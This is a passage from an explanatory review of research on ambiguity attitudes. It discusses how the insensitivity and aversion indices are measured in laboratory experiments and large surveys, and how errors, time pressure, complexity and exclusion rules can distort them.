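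| Variational | part or all of the range, depending on the prize | usually a partial hedge |
| Smooth, averse | part of the range, nearly all of it for very large prizes | usually a partial hedge |

The alpha-maxmin result, which Schmidt proves in an online appendix, limits what the method can show. The person with a range of 30% to 70% and α = 0.625 splits her tickets only when k is between 0.45 and 0.55. That interval is 0.10 long, which equals her b, although her range is 0.40 wide. The length also equals b in decision-weight models, because the interval always runs from the matching probability of the event to 1 minus that of its opposite. In the smooth model with a small prize, Schmidt finds that the length is approximately curvature times variance times the utility of the prize, which is also the formula for b. So unless a person considers only the worst case or the prize is large,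 the mixing interval combines perception and attitude just as b does.

Comparing a person's results for two events can still provide information about her perception if her attitude is the same for both. Schmidt suggests recovering the range itself in the alpha-maxmin model by first measuring α with an urn about which participants know nothing. If the person in the example considers every chance from 0% to 100% for that urn, her mixing interval for it has a length of 2α − 1, or 0.25. Her mixing interval for the natural event has a length of 0.10, and dividing this by 0.25 gives the correct width of her range for that event, 0.40.

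This assumes that α is the same for urns and natural events, which the Italian data from Lotito and colleagues make doubtful. In the group that bet on the interest spread, the median indices imply an α of 0.83 for the urn and 0.53 for the Italian spread. These figures are rough because they come from ratios of medians. The urn's red balls shrank both a and b by the same factor, so they do not affect the estimates of α.

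Ambiguity seekers never split their tickets, so the basic task cannot distinguish them from neutral people. Schmidt proposes a version with two choices, one limited to splits that favour the event and the other to splits that favour its opposite. A person who considers only the best case chooses the most extreme split both times whenever k is inside her range, which reveals the range. The experiment did not include this version.

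### What 88 students did with their tickets

Schmidt tested the basic task with 88 students in Frankfurt and a prize of €10. An urn held 90 balls. Thirty were blue, and an unknown number, at most 60, had dots. Students also bet on whether the German stock index would rise and whether another participant would defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. For each event, k varied from 0.1 to 0.9, and students could back the event, back its opposite or hedge completely. The table shows how many students hedged at two or more values of k.

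| Event | Share who hedged at two or more values |
|---|---|
| Blue ball (known chance) | 15% |
| Dotted ball | 40% |
| Stock index rises | 32% |
| Other participant defects | 29% |

Schmidt concludes that students saw almost as much ambiguity in the natural events as in the urn. Neither natural event differed significantly from the dotted ball, but "almost as much" may be too strong. The chance of a blue ball was known, so the 15% hedging rate for that ball roughly measures how many people hedge because of errors or other reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Subtracting that 15% leaves 25 points of hedging for the dotted ball, and 17 and 14 for the natural events. Hedging on the dotted ball fell sharply after students saw ten draws from the urn, as it should if information reduces perceived ambiguity.

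Schmidt also fitted a model that allows for errors, probability weighting and hedging across questions. The estimated average width of the range is 0.40 for the dotted ball, 0.37 for the stock index, 0.36 for the other participant and 0.06 for the blue ball. These estimates depend on using variational preferences, which rule out ambiguity seeking.

In a second round, students used a slider to choose any split in steps of 10%. Schmidt measured how close each split came to a complete hedge and called this mixing intensity. Differences between students explained 72% of its variation, or 46% after adjusting for the number of students, while differences between events explained about 1%. Intensity was unrelated to whether students hedged at several values of k. These results fit the idea that intensity reflects a personal attitude and the mixing interval reflects perception. But students could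 also differ consistently if each had a habit of leaving the slider near a particular position.

Only 8% of the results for individual events showed complete hedging throughout, although the worst-case and alpha-maxmin models both predict it. Schmidt sees this as evidence for variational or smooth preferences. The fitted model gives students an average probability of 51% of looking only at the worst case, but this is weak evidence against Schmidt's interpretation because the prior was already 50% and the choices barely changed the average.

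## Whether the two numbers respond to different causes

The theories disagree about what a and b represent, but experiments can test whether the two numbers have different causes. Researchers have tried making events harder to predict and giving people less time to think. If b reflects how much people dislike ambiguity and a reflects how poorly they judge likelihood, either change should raise a without changing b.

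Different causes can raise *a* by the same amount, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose something raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.6 for the person in the earlier examples, whose *b* is 0.1.

| What changed | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the slope of her line | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| The range of probabilities she considers (alpha-maxmin, same α) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| A third of her answers became random | 0.6 | 0.07 |

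These explanations differ only in their effect on b, by about 0.08 at most, and not at all for a person whose b is zero. So if an experiment raises a and barely changes b, careless answers could be the reason, but a stronger dislike of ambiguity is not.

### Why a zero correlation is weaker evidence

Many studies find that a and b are uncorrelated across people. Henkel, for example, found a correlation of 0.01. This seems to support the idea that the two numbers measure different things, but it supports it only weakly. Substituting the formulas for the six-bet design gives

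Cov(a, b) = 3 · (Var(mc) − Var(ms))

where ms and mc are a person's average matching probabilities for single events and pairs, and the variances run across people. The correlation is therefore zero whenever people differ from one another as much in their answers about pairs as in their answers about single events. That can happen whether or not a and b have a common cause.

Suppose half of a group has α = 0.75 and the other half has α = 0.25. In each half, equal numbers of people consider probability ranges 0.2 wide and 0.8 wide. The values of b are then 0.1 and 0.4 in the first half and −0.1 and −0.4 in the second. Across the whole group, a and b are uncorrelated, yet a wider range changes both numbers for every person.

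An unchanged average b after an experimental change has the same weakness. If everyone's range in this group widened from 0.2 to 0.8, the average b would stay at zero while each person's b quadrupled in size. A researcher would notice the change only by looking at the spread of b.

Errors also push the correlation between a and b towards zero. If they are independent and equally large for all six bets, they increase both variances by the same amount but leave the covariance unchanged.

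The Dutch survey is more informative. In it, b carried over fully from stock-market bets to climate bets, while a carried over only partly. But that comparison doesn't identify a cause either, which would take an experiment that changes a possible cause.

### Weather four days and eight weeks ahead

Henkel made temperature changes more ambiguous by asking about changes eight weeks ahead instead of four days ahead. The average a rose from 0.46 to 0.66 for one set of events and from 0.51 to 0.67 for the other, while the average b stayed close to −0.13. For the first set, a rose for 60% of participants and fell for 27%. For the second, it rose for 55% and fell for 35%.

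Henkel also asked participants how ambiguous the events seemed to them. They first gave a best guess of the probability of each of the three events, and the guesses had to total 100%. They then moved a slider between "absolutely imprecise" and "absolutely precise", and each step towards imprecision widened the range around the guess by one percentage point in each direction. The average width was 0.27 for the near events and 0.45 for the distant ones, and more than three quarters of participants gave wider ranges for the distant events.

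People who stated wider ranges also tended to have a higher a, but not a higher b.

| Events | Correlation of stated range with a | Correlation of stated range with b |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, wide middle event | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Four days, narrow middle event | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| Eight weeks, wide middle event | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Eight weeks, narrow middle event | 0.43 | 0.10 |

One of the four correlations with b is statistically significant (−0.24), but their direction is inconsistent. After correction for measurement error, the correlation with a is 0.63 for near events and 0.51 for distant ones.

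The changes within each person are more convincing because they connect a participant's a to how the delay changed her own perception. On average, a fell by 0.10 among the quarter of participants whose ranges widened least or narrowed, and rose by 0.43 among the quarter whose ranges widened most.

However, stated ranges leave much of the insensitivity index a unexplained. In a regression over all the answers, predicted a was 0.32 for a participant who stated no range, and 0.70 higher for a range of 1. The average range widened by 0.18, which predicts a rise in a of about 0.13, but the actual rises were 0.20 and 0.16. The alpha-maxmin prediction that a equals the width of the stated range failed for most people. The two differed by about 0.3 on average, and by less than 0.1 for only 16% to 27% of participants.

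Henkel also found that stated ranges explained 24% of the variation in a and practically none in b. Fixed differences between participants explained another 39% for a and 66% for b. Henkel attributes these fixed differences to preferences, but they would include anything else that stays the same for a person throughout the experiment, such as a habit of switching near the middle of every list.

### Could the delay have changed something else?

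Participants earned nothing for stating their ranges. Henkel gives good reasons for this, including that no experimenter can know the true width of someone's range. But unpaid answers may be careless, and a participant who clicks near the middle of every slider and every list will seem both to perceive a lot of ambiguity and to be insensitive. Henkel replies that participants stated wider ranges for more distant events, which inattentive people would not have done. This is a good argument against participants having been careless throughout, but they may still have taken less care over distant events.

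The stability of b gives some evidence about whether random answers caused the rise in a. To raise a from 0.46 to 0.66, an additional 37% of the answers would have to be random, which would shrink b from −0.13 to −0.08. For the other set of events, an additional 33% would have to be random, which would shrink b to −0.09. The actual values of b for distant events were −0.14 and −0.11. Random answers therefore fit less well than a change in slope, though they miss the actual values by only about 0.04 on average.

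Two other results are relevant to carelessness. The correlation between stated range and a grew from 0.42 in the first part of the experiment to 0.56 in the fourth, so initial confusion did not produce it. But a itself also rose by 0.06 to 0.10 after the first part, which might indicate tiredness. Henkel randomised which events came first, so tiredness cannot explain the difference between near and distant events.

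The delay may also have changed people's beliefs. Weather forecasts are informative four days ahead and nearly useless eight weeks ahead, so a participant may have been fairly sure about the near event and had no idea about the distant one. If matching probabilities lie on a curve, this change alone raises a. On the Goldstein–Einhorn curve used earlier, a person with beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a = 0.38, and the same person with equal beliefs has a = 0.49. That difference is more than half the rise Henkel found. The effect would be smaller for participants with less definite beliefs, and participants' stated best guesses could show how strong it was.

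The steady b is also hard to explain with the alpha-maxmin model, although Henkel's results otherwise support the model's explanation of a. In that model, b is proportional to the width of the range when α is fixed. The average b should therefore have gone from −0.13 to −0.19 for one set of events and to −0.17 for the other, and its standard deviation should have risen from about 0.23 to about 0.3. But the average hardly changed, and the standard deviations for distant events were 0.23 and 0.26. The model fits these figures only if participants' α moved closer to 0.5 just as the range widened. It is simpler to suppose that b does not depend on the range as the model requires.

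### Less time to think

The 2018 experiment by Baillon and colleagues kept the events the same but put some participants under time pressure, which raised the insensitivity index a but not the aversion index b. The researchers count this as support for the two indices because they find the result plausible. Someone in a hurry has less time to work out how likely an event is, but no obvious reason to dislike ambiguity more.

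People in a hurry also make more mistakes, and in this experiment mistakes would have had almost the same effect. Henkel reports an average b between −0.06 and −0.11 in its data. Suppose time pressure makes a fifth of the answers random. A person with a = 0.4 and b = −0.10 will then appear to have a = 0.52 and b = −0.08. A researcher would easily detect the first change but need a very large sample to detect the second. The result shows that time pressure does not create ambiguity aversion, but not whether hurried people perceive more ambiguity or just answer less carefully.

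The thesis *How does Time Pressure Affect Individual Attitudes towards Uncertainty?* addresses this problem with a preregistered survey experiment on 264 participants that estimated errors separately from preferences. Time pressure had no significant effect on aversion to risk or to ambiguity, but suggestive evidence indicated that it raised a, which repeats the 2018 pattern, and that it made answers to the ambiguity questions noisier. The thesis also found that noise biased a in the baseline measurements. Because the evidence for both the rise in a and the added noise is weak, errors could account for anywhere from a small share to nearly all of that rise.

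Asking each participant some of the questions twice would help. Her two answers to the same question should be further apart under time pressure than without it if time pressure makes her answer at random more often, but just as close together if it only flattens her line.

### Learning about newly listed shares

The opposite manipulation, giving people more information, should lower a. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) did this in *Learning under ambiguity*, using shares newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. These shares have no trading history, so the experimenter can control what participants know about past returns. The 64 participants were finance students in Rotterdam. They had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting, and were paid based on one of their choices.

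For each share, and for different amounts of past data, the students valued four bets on its price on a particular day. The bets paid more if the price rose by at least 0.5%, if it fell by at least 0.5%, if it moved by less than that, or if it did anything except fall by at least 0.5%. After estimating each student's utility for money, the researchers converted the valuations into decision weights W. The two indices follow from

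b = 1 − W(not down) − W(down)

a = b + 2 · (W(middle) + W(up) − W(not down))

As students received more information, a fell but b did not change. The researchers had expected both to fall, because earlier studies had found that people are less pessimistic about sources they know well. The students' choices moved closer to expected utility but still deviated from it significantly.

These indices are calculated from sums of money rather than matching probabilities, so they also reflect how the students treat known chances. This affects the size of the indices more than the direction in which they change, because information about a share should not alter how someone values a lottery. If a student's line for known chances has a slope of 0.7, a fall of 0.10 in the *a* calculated from sums of money corresponds to a fall of about 0.14 in the *a* calculated from matching probabilities.

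The experiment may have missed a small change in b, but if it could detect a change in a, it should also have been able to detect an equally large change in b. This is because errors affect b much less than a in this design. If the four weights have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the resulting error has a standard deviation of 1.4 · s in b and 4.2 · s in a.

Students could also produce this result by answering more randomly about shares they knew nothing about. This is plausible because a person with no idea what a share will do may think any answer is as good as another, and take more care once she has some data. Her a will then fall as she learns, even if her attitude to ambiguity never changes. The average b would hardly change if it was already close to zero.

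Information sometimes affects b too. Klingebiel and Zhu's participants disliked urns more when they had seen fewer balls drawn from them. The experiment varied how much people knew about an urn's composition, much as Baillon and colleagues varied what people knew about shares, but here aversion responded. Perhaps ten draws reduce people's doubts about an urn more than a few past returns reduce their doubts about a share. The finding that information affects only a may therefore not apply to other sources of uncertainty.

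### Uncertainty about one's own best choice

A participant may have a clear belief about the weather and still not know at which row of a list she should switch. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, argue that this kind of doubt explains much of people's insensitivity to probabilities. In their model, a person forms a noisy impression of her best answer and combines it with a default, d, which is the answer she would give without thinking. On average,

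answer = λ · best answer + (1 − λ) · d

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for harder problems. The default is somewhere in the middle of the scale, so the answers form a line that is too flat. If d is one half, this is the same formula as for a person who answers at random with probability 1 − λ. Enke and Graeber point out the similarity and accept both interpretations.

In one experiment, 500 online participants stated the sum of money they valued as much as a lottery with a known chance of winning a prize of between $15 and $25. They then said how certain they were that the lottery was worth within 50 cents of that sum to them. They expressed some doubt about more than 80% of their answers. The more doubt they expressed, the less their valuations responded to the chance of winning. When they expressed no doubt, the median valuation showed almost no distortion of probabilities.

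Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder by writing the chances as algebraic expressions or by turning simple lotteries into multi-stage ones. Doubt increased and the valuations became less sensitive to probability, even though the chances were known throughout. They found similar patterns when people estimated probabilities after seeing coloured balls drawn from a bag and when they forecast the American stock market.

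If this account is right, much of people's insensitivity has nothing to do with ambiguity. Matching probabilities should remove the part that also affects known chances. Suppose a person treats both kinds of bet according to the model, with λ equal to k for known chances and u for ambiguous events:

w(p) = k · p + (1 − k) · d

W(E) = u · P + (1 − u) · d

Setting w(m) equal to W(E) and solving for m gives a straight line with

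a = 1 − u/k

b = (1 − 2d) · a

If she is as unsure how to value known bets as ambiguous ones, *u* equals *k* and *a* is zero, however insensitive she is to both. So *a* measures only the additional doubt that ambiguity causes. For example, if *k* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.42, then *a* = 0.4.

By the equation for b, this additional doubt leaves b unchanged only if the default is exactly one half. If the default is 0.375, the person with a = 0.4 has b = 0.1, and anything that adds to her doubt about ambiguous bets raises both a and b. The line is identical to the alpha-maxmin line, with d in place of 1 − α. Matching probabilities therefore cannot distinguish a person who considers a range of probabilities and weighs the worst case heavily from one who has a single belief, doubts her judgement and falls back on a low default.

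This derivation assumes that she values the two bets separately and then compares the values. If she compares the bets directly, she may be unsure which row to switch in, and that doubt will pull her answer towards the middle of the list. Matching probabilities do not remove this effect, so she would look insensitive even if both bets had known chances. Schmidt's students sometimes hedged on a ball with a known chance, which suggests that some apparent reactions to ambiguity arise without ambiguity.

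Making the known lottery harder to understand, for instance by stating its chance as an algebraic expression, would lower a in the first version and raise it in the second. In the first, k might fall from 0.7 to 0.5, which would reduce a from 0.4 to 0.16.

Cognitive uncertainty also complicates the interpretation of Henkel's slider. Henkel adapted it from earlier experiments by Enke and Graeber, in which people widened a band around their own answer to show how unsure they were of it. A participant who has trouble turning what she knows about the weather into a percentage may well call her guess imprecise, even if she isn't considering a set of probabilities. The correlation between a and stated ranges could then come from participants' doubt about their own judgement as much as from perceived ambiguity. Henkel replies that theories of ambiguity differ conceptually from theories of cognitive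 noise, and that the six-bet design separates a from b and from insensitivity to known chances, which Enke and Graeber's design does not. Both points are correct, but they don't show what participants meant when they moved the slider.

An experiment could ask people both how much information they lacked and how well they had used the information they had. Enke and Graeber asked only the second question about stock-market forecasts. If answers to it predicted the insensitivity index a as well as stated ranges do, there would be no special reason to attribute insensitivity to perceived ambiguity.

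### An ambiguous bet that cannot be worse

Difficulty may affect b as well. The usual explanation for ambiguity aversion is that people fear the odds may be bad. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested a bet for which this fear makes no sense. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. The participant draws a ball from one of the urns, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins $3 if the two colours match. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

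p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2 · (p − 1/2)²

The known urn gives a 50% chance, while the unknown urn gives 50% if its colours are even and more if they are uneven. If a third of the balls are red, for example, the chance is 5/9. If every proportion is equally likely, the average chance is 2/3.

In an online experiment, 708 Americans stated what sum of money was as good to them as each bet, and 55% valued the known urn more highly. Neither the alpha-maxmin model nor the smooth model can easily explain this, because even in the worst case the unknown urn is as good as the known one.

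Random answers alone cannot produce this majority. Someone who values both bets at random will rank the known urn higher slightly less than half the time, because some valuations will be equal. Someone who understands the bets but makes errors should rank it higher even less often. With 708 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 59%. But errors make 55% a poor estimate of how many people really prefer the known urn. Jabarian and Lazarus had already excluded 172 people for failing comprehension or attention checks, or for giving two valuations of the same bet that differed by more than $1. The remaining people's valuations of the same bet could still differ by up to $1, which is a lot for a $3 prize.

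Misunderstanding is a more serious alternative. A participant might think that the contents of the unknown urn can change between draws. If the chance of red is 30% on the first draw and 70% on the second, the colours match only 42% of the time. One of the four versions of the experiment tested for this belief. Another tested whether people fail to see that uneven colours help. Its participants compared two-draw bets that were both ambiguous, and they correctly favoured the more uneven urn. They then preferred the known urn to the unknown one as strongly as participants who had not made this comparison. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. That is possible, but someone can recognise that an uneven urn is better when comparing two urns and still not apply this to an urn whose contents she doesn't know.

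People may instead dislike bets that are hard to evaluate. The known urn requires one calculation, while the unknown urn requires the participant to think through many possible compositions. Jabarian and Lazarus cite an experiment by Epstein and Halevy in which both options were ambiguous. Of the participants whose choices were consistent, 21.6% strictly preferred betting on the colour of a single ball from an unknown urn to betting that two balls from it would match. If they disliked ambiguity, they should have preferred the two-ball bet, which has at least a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The two-ball bet's greater complexity is a better explanation for their choice.

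Aversion to ambiguity is also correlated with aversion to lotteries that have several stages but known chances. Halevy found a close relationship between the two in 2007, and Jabarian and Lazarus report that a later replication, which corrected for measurement error, found a correlation that may be close to 1. The people who dislike ambiguous urns may therefore largely be the same people who dislike complicated ones.

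Cognitive uncertainty can produce this dislike, but only if the default is low. Suppose a participant considers every proportion in the unknown urn equally likely, so that the urn's correct value is 2/3 of the prize. A default of one half would lower her valuation of that urn, but never below her valuation of the known urn. If the default is 0.3, and λ is 0.9 for the known urn and 0.4 for the unknown one, she values them at 0.48 and 0.45 respectively. For ordinary ambiguous bets, the same default implies that b is 0.4 times a, so making such bets harder to evaluate would raise both her indices.

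A researcher can estimate how much complexity contributes to a and b by calculating both for a lottery with several stages and known probabilities. Li, Fairley and Fenneman's compound-lottery group comes close to such a test, and its indices were similar to those of the groups that faced real ambiguity.

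## What large surveys find and where they disagree

Most of the experiments described so far recruited students or online volunteers. Large surveys measure a and b among ordinary people, and researchers can compare both measures with education, wealth and savings. But respondents answer at home, in a hurry and without an experimenter to ask, so researchers have to simplify the task, which affects the results.

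### Fitting the task into a questionnaire

Two or three bets on an urn are enough for both indices, but every natural source takes six.

Familiar material can make so many bets bearable. Li (2017), in *Are the poor worse at dealing with ambiguity?*, made the task resemble a language exercise for 180 Chinese secondary school students. They saw phrases in unfamiliar languages or dialects, each with three possible meanings. For the Dutch phrase "let op", these were "pay attention", "upward" and "give up". The students bet on one or two meanings, or on a draw from a box of 100 numbered tickets. The six phrases required 36 choice lists, which the students completed on paper in a session of about an hour.

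Another way is to guide people through the choices. In the Dutch six-wave panel, new respondents first made a practice choice between a 25% lottery and a bet that €1,000 invested in the stock index would end up below €1,050. According to the questionnaire that von Gaudecker and colleagues published, the screen then asked respondents whether they would win if the investment were worth €1,030, and explained the answer. Respondents also spun a practice wheel of fortune. During the real questions, a separate screen announced each change of event, because a respondent who misses the change will give the same answer twice and look insensitive.

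Surveys also differ in how much of respondents' confusion they can detect. Students in Li's study filled in every row of each list themselves. They switched back and forth between the two options in 26.8% of the lists from a poor rural school and 4.6% of those from a city school, which is inconsistent because the known chance only rises from row to row. When a computer completes the list after one click, respondents can't switch back and forth, so this confusion isn't recorded.

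Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, used a different check. They surveyed 127 American physicians and 130 other Americans online in April 2020, with bets on the daily number of new COVID-19 cases and on the Dow Jones share index. Participants had to answer a comprehension question before starting, and later repeated one randomly chosen list for each source. The first and second answers did not differ significantly on average, but this could hide large differences for individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The size of the gap between each person's two answers would be more informative.

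### Does it matter whether the prizes are real?

The main surveys all used real prizes, usually worth €10 to €20, and paid for one randomly chosen decision. Gao and colleagues announced in advance that payments would depend on a random number that an American government institute would publish at a stated time, so that participants could check the draw.

Respondents gain very little money by answering precisely. Consider a survey that offers a €15 prize and randomly draws one row from one of 28 choice lists for payment. Suppose a respondent whose true matching probability is 0.40 carelessly switches at 0.60. She loses out only if the drawn row lies between those values, which happens a fifth of the time if this list is drawn and its rows are evenly spaced. Her chance of winning is then 10 percentage points lower on average. Her expected loss is therefore 2 percentage points, or 30 cents,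 if this list is drawn, and about one cent given the 1 in 28 chance of that. If payment improves answers, it probably does so by making people take the whole survey seriously.

Few studies directly compare real and hypothetical prizes. Gneezy and co-authors measured attitudes to risk and ambiguity together in 2015 and found no difference between the two kinds of prize. The evidence for risk alone is mixed. Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon found in 2011 that real payment changed choices about gains but not about losses.

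A finding that payment makes no difference is also hard to interpret. If hypothetical prizes made an extra fifth of the answers random, a group's a would rise from 0.4 to 0.52, but its b would fall only from 0.1 to 0.08. The standard deviations in the Dutch urn survey were about 0.44 for a and 0.42 for b. With that much variation, a study would need about 210 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change in a, and about 6,900 per group for the same chance of detecting the change in b. A study that measures only aversion could easily find no effect of payment, even if unpaid respondents answer much more carelessly.

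### The averages

In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker used urns with members of the Dutch panel that later took part in the six-wave study. Dimmock, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg used urns with a representative American sample in their 2015 paper on the alpha-maxmin model. Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg (2024) surveyed Dutch investors about a share they knew, the Dutch stock index, a world stock index and Bitcoin. Von Gaudecker and colleagues compare their own results with those from this investor survey.

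| Survey | People | Source | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population | 666 | Urns | 0.12 | about 0.4 |
| American population | representative sample | Urns | 0.05 | about 0.4 |
| Dutch investors | 295 | Four investments | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Dutch six-wave panel | 2,177 | Stock index | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Chinese students, rural | 89 | Foreign phrases | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Chinese students, urban | 91 | Foreign phrases | −0.02 | 0.38 |
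| American physicians | 127 | COVID-19 and share index | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Other Americans | 130 | COVID-19 and share index | 0.13 | 0.96 |

The figures are plain indices, except the American b, which is an estimate for a representative person. Both indices have the opposite sign in Li's summary table, but the average matching probabilities in the same table give the values shown here.

Average aversion is mild in every survey, but people differ widely. In *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2013) classified half of a representative American sample as ambiguity-averse, 12% as neutral and 37% as seeking. In the investor survey, about 58% were averse and 30% seeking.

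The other Americans in the physician study had an average a of 1.05 for the share index, which is within sampling error of 1, the limit for consistent answers. As a group, they priced bets on the index as though it made no difference whether a bet covered one event or two.

### Why a is higher for shares than for urns

Differences between respondents can't explain much of the gap, because the urn respondents and the six-wave respondents came from the same Dutch panel. The gap also remains among investors. In the investor survey's comparison, the 126 people in the urn study who owned financial assets had an average a of 0.35, against 0.71 for the survey's own four investments after exclusions.

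Exclusion rules explain only a little of the disagreement. According to von Gaudecker and colleagues, the investors' median *a* for the Dutch index was 1 with everyone included and 0.89 with only valid values. The urn averages include many people with a negative *a*, which lowers the averages.

The choice of events could also contribute. If matching probabilities lie on a curve, an urn task with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 measures a different part of that curve than three natural events and their pairs. On the Goldstein–Einhorn curve with γ = 0.5, the urn task gives a = 0.38, and the natural task gives 0.49 if the events are equally likely. The difference shrinks as insensitivity grows, so someone with a = 0.8 in the natural task would have a = 0.74 in the urn task.

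Random answers could raise a from 0.4 to 0.8 only if they made up two thirds of all answers, and b would then fall from 0.12 to 0.04, but the investors' b was 0.18. This evidence against random answers isn't conclusive, because the investors' most common obvious mistake was to choose the known chance in every row, which raises b. However, about a quarter of respondents in both the urn survey and the investor survey had an a above 1, so there is no sign that the investors were much more careless.

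A less obvious kind of error depends on the layout of the list. In the investor survey, all events had the same list, so a respondent who always switched in the middle row had a = 1. One laboratory study used lists whose middle row stood for 35% when the bet covered one event and 70% when it covered two. The same habit then gives

a = 1 − 3 · (0.70 − 0.35) = −0.05

and the respondent looks almost perfectly sensitive. The second layout also tells people which events the researcher considers more likely. Neither list is neutral, and the more often respondents fall back on the middle row, the more the average a depends on the researcher's choice of layout.

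There is still good reason to think part of the gap is real. A respondent can count the colours in an urn and work out that one colour in ten should get a 10% chance, but judging whether an index will rise by 4% in a month takes knowledge most people lack. The investors' a was lower for the familiar share (0.69) than for the other investments. In the 2018 laboratory experiment with time pressure, students who bet on the Dutch index over the next 25 minutes had an average a between 0.15 and 0.34, far below the investors' 0.83 for the same index over a month. The participants, the lists and the time horizon all differed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. No study has yet given the same people bets on both urns and shares with identical lists and comparable likelihoods.

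### Are risk-averse people more ambiguity-averse?

Surveys disagree on how ambiguity aversion and ambiguity-generated insensitivity are related. Von Gaudecker and colleagues find zero correlation in their own data after controlling for other characteristics. They list two surveys that found a positive relationship (the American survey of 2015 and the investor survey) and two that found a negative one (the Dutch urn survey and a study by Delavande, Ganguli and Mengel).

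The source of uncertainty doesn't explain why these results differ, since the two urn surveys disagree. The choice of index doesn't explain it either. The American survey measured aversion with α, which could in principle rank people differently from b, but Peijnenburg and co-authors found that risk aversion was related to α and not to perceived ambiguity, which their model measures as a. If α rises with risk aversion and a stays the same, b must also rise.

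The difference in how the surveys measured risk aversion is a more promising explanation. The investor survey used choice lists much like those for ambiguity, so a respondent who picked whichever option looked safer, without thinking about the numbers, would appear averse to both risk and ambiguity. The six-wave panel measured risk aversion with a separate set of questions, including a general self-assessment, so habits in filling in lists were less likely to create a correlation.

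Careless respondents can also make the correlation between b and risk aversion either positive or negative. Random answers push b towards zero. If they also make these respondents look unusually risk-averse, the group combines low b with high risk aversion, which makes the correlation across the whole sample more negative. If random answers make them look risk-neutral instead, the correlation becomes more positive. The direction depends on where the middle of the risk list lies.

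A straight-line correlation may also be the wrong way to summarize how risk aversion relates to ambiguity aversion. In the six-wave panel, the near-neutral type was clearly less risk-averse than the other types, including the ambiguity-seeking one, so risk aversion rises on both sides of ambiguity neutrality. The correlation will tend to be positive in a sample with many strongly ambiguity-averse people and negative in one with many ambiguity seekers, even if the underlying relationship is the same in both.

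### Opposite results for education

Better-educated people had a lower insensitivity index, *a*, in the Dutch urn survey, the investor survey and the six-wave panel. But in the American survey of 2015, college-educated people perceived more ambiguity and were more averse to it.

Random answers can explain why graduates looked more averse to ambiguity in the American survey, but not why they looked less sensitive. Suppose everyone has insensitivity a = 0.4 and aversion b = 0.1, but 5% of graduates' answers and 30% of other people's answers are random. Graduates will appear to have a = 0.43 and b = 0.095, and the others a = 0.58 and b = 0.07. Graduates then look both more averse and more sensitive than the others, so correcting for random answers would probably widen the gap in a that the survey found.

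A different misunderstanding fits both findings. Someone who doesn't notice that an urn's contents are unknown will treat it like the known urn, so m = P and both a and b are 0. If 30% of the less educated overlook the ambiguity and nobody else does, their averages fall to a = 0.28 and b = 0.07, below the graduates on both counts. This is a conjecture, but *You need to recognise ambiguity to avoid it* (2018) gives it some support. In that study, people who understood a complicated task well were ambiguity-averse, while those who understood it poorly chose at random and came out close to neutral. Ambiguity is also easier to overlook with an urn than with shares, because an urn has an obvious probability to fall back on. The conjecture wouldn't explain why the Dutch urn survey found the opposite, unless its instructions were clearer.

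Gao and colleagues found another pattern, in which b was 0.41 lower among people with a master's degree, and 0.31 lower among people with a doctorate, than among those without a bachelor's degree. However, education and profession were closely linked in this sample. By the published percentages, only 8 of the 127 physicians lacked a graduate degree and only 29 of the other 130 participants had one, so these 37 people largely determine the estimates. The physicians were no less averse than the other participants.

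The physicians had a lower a than the other participants for the share index, by 0.24. For COVID-19 the difference was 0.07 and not significant, and Gao and colleagues conclude that physicians lost their advantage when they faced a new disease. But the change in the advantage between the two sources, 0.17, was not significant either (standard error 0.10). The physicians' own a was nearly the same for both sources, at 0.81 and 0.79, while the other participants had a lower a for COVID-19 than for shares, perhaps because the news reported case numbers every day.

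Li's results suggest that income and schooling aren't related to a and b in a consistent direction either. Among the rural students, a was 0.14 lower and b was 0.05 lower for each extra 1,000 yuan of household income. Among the urban students, those from richer families had a slightly higher a and no difference in b, and those with better grades had a higher a. Confusion may have affected the rural result, since the regressions could use only 269 of the 534 possible student-phrase combinations, mostly because students switched several times within a list. Li found the same patterns with a model that allowed for decision errors, which makes errors a less likely explanation among the students who remained.

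### How exclusions change the results

The evidence that a is a trait people carry from one source to another depends heavily on which values researchers exclude. In the investor survey, the correlation of a across the four investments was 0.16 with all values included and 0.45 after the researchers dropped every value above 1 or below 0. The share of the variation that they attributed to error fell from 75% to 47%. For b, the correlation was 0.69 without any exclusions.

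If errors are independent across sources, the correlation is the share of the variance in *a* that comes from lasting differences between people. If the filter left those differences unchanged, a rise from 0.16 to 0.45 would mean that it removed 64% of the total variance. That is plausible, because impossible values lie far from the average and so add a lot to the variance.

But this filter, like the exclusion of people who contradict themselves, mostly affects insensitive people. If someone has a true a of 0.9 and each of her six answers has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the values of a that pass the filter average 0.76. Among the investors, the filter lowered the average a from 0.79 to 0.71, and some of that drop would have occurred even if everyone had answered carefully.

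The higher correlation, 0.45, may also partly reflect lasting habits in how people answer. A respondent who switches in the same row of every list has a = 1 for all four investments. Because 1 is a permitted value, the filter keeps her, and her four identical values raise the correlation. So 0.16 understates how far insensitivity carries over between sources, but 0.45 could be too high or too low. The six-wave panel's comparison of shares and climate, which used repeated measurements to correct for errors, gave 0.60, but that correction doesn't remove lasting habits either.

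### Which number predicts who owns shares?

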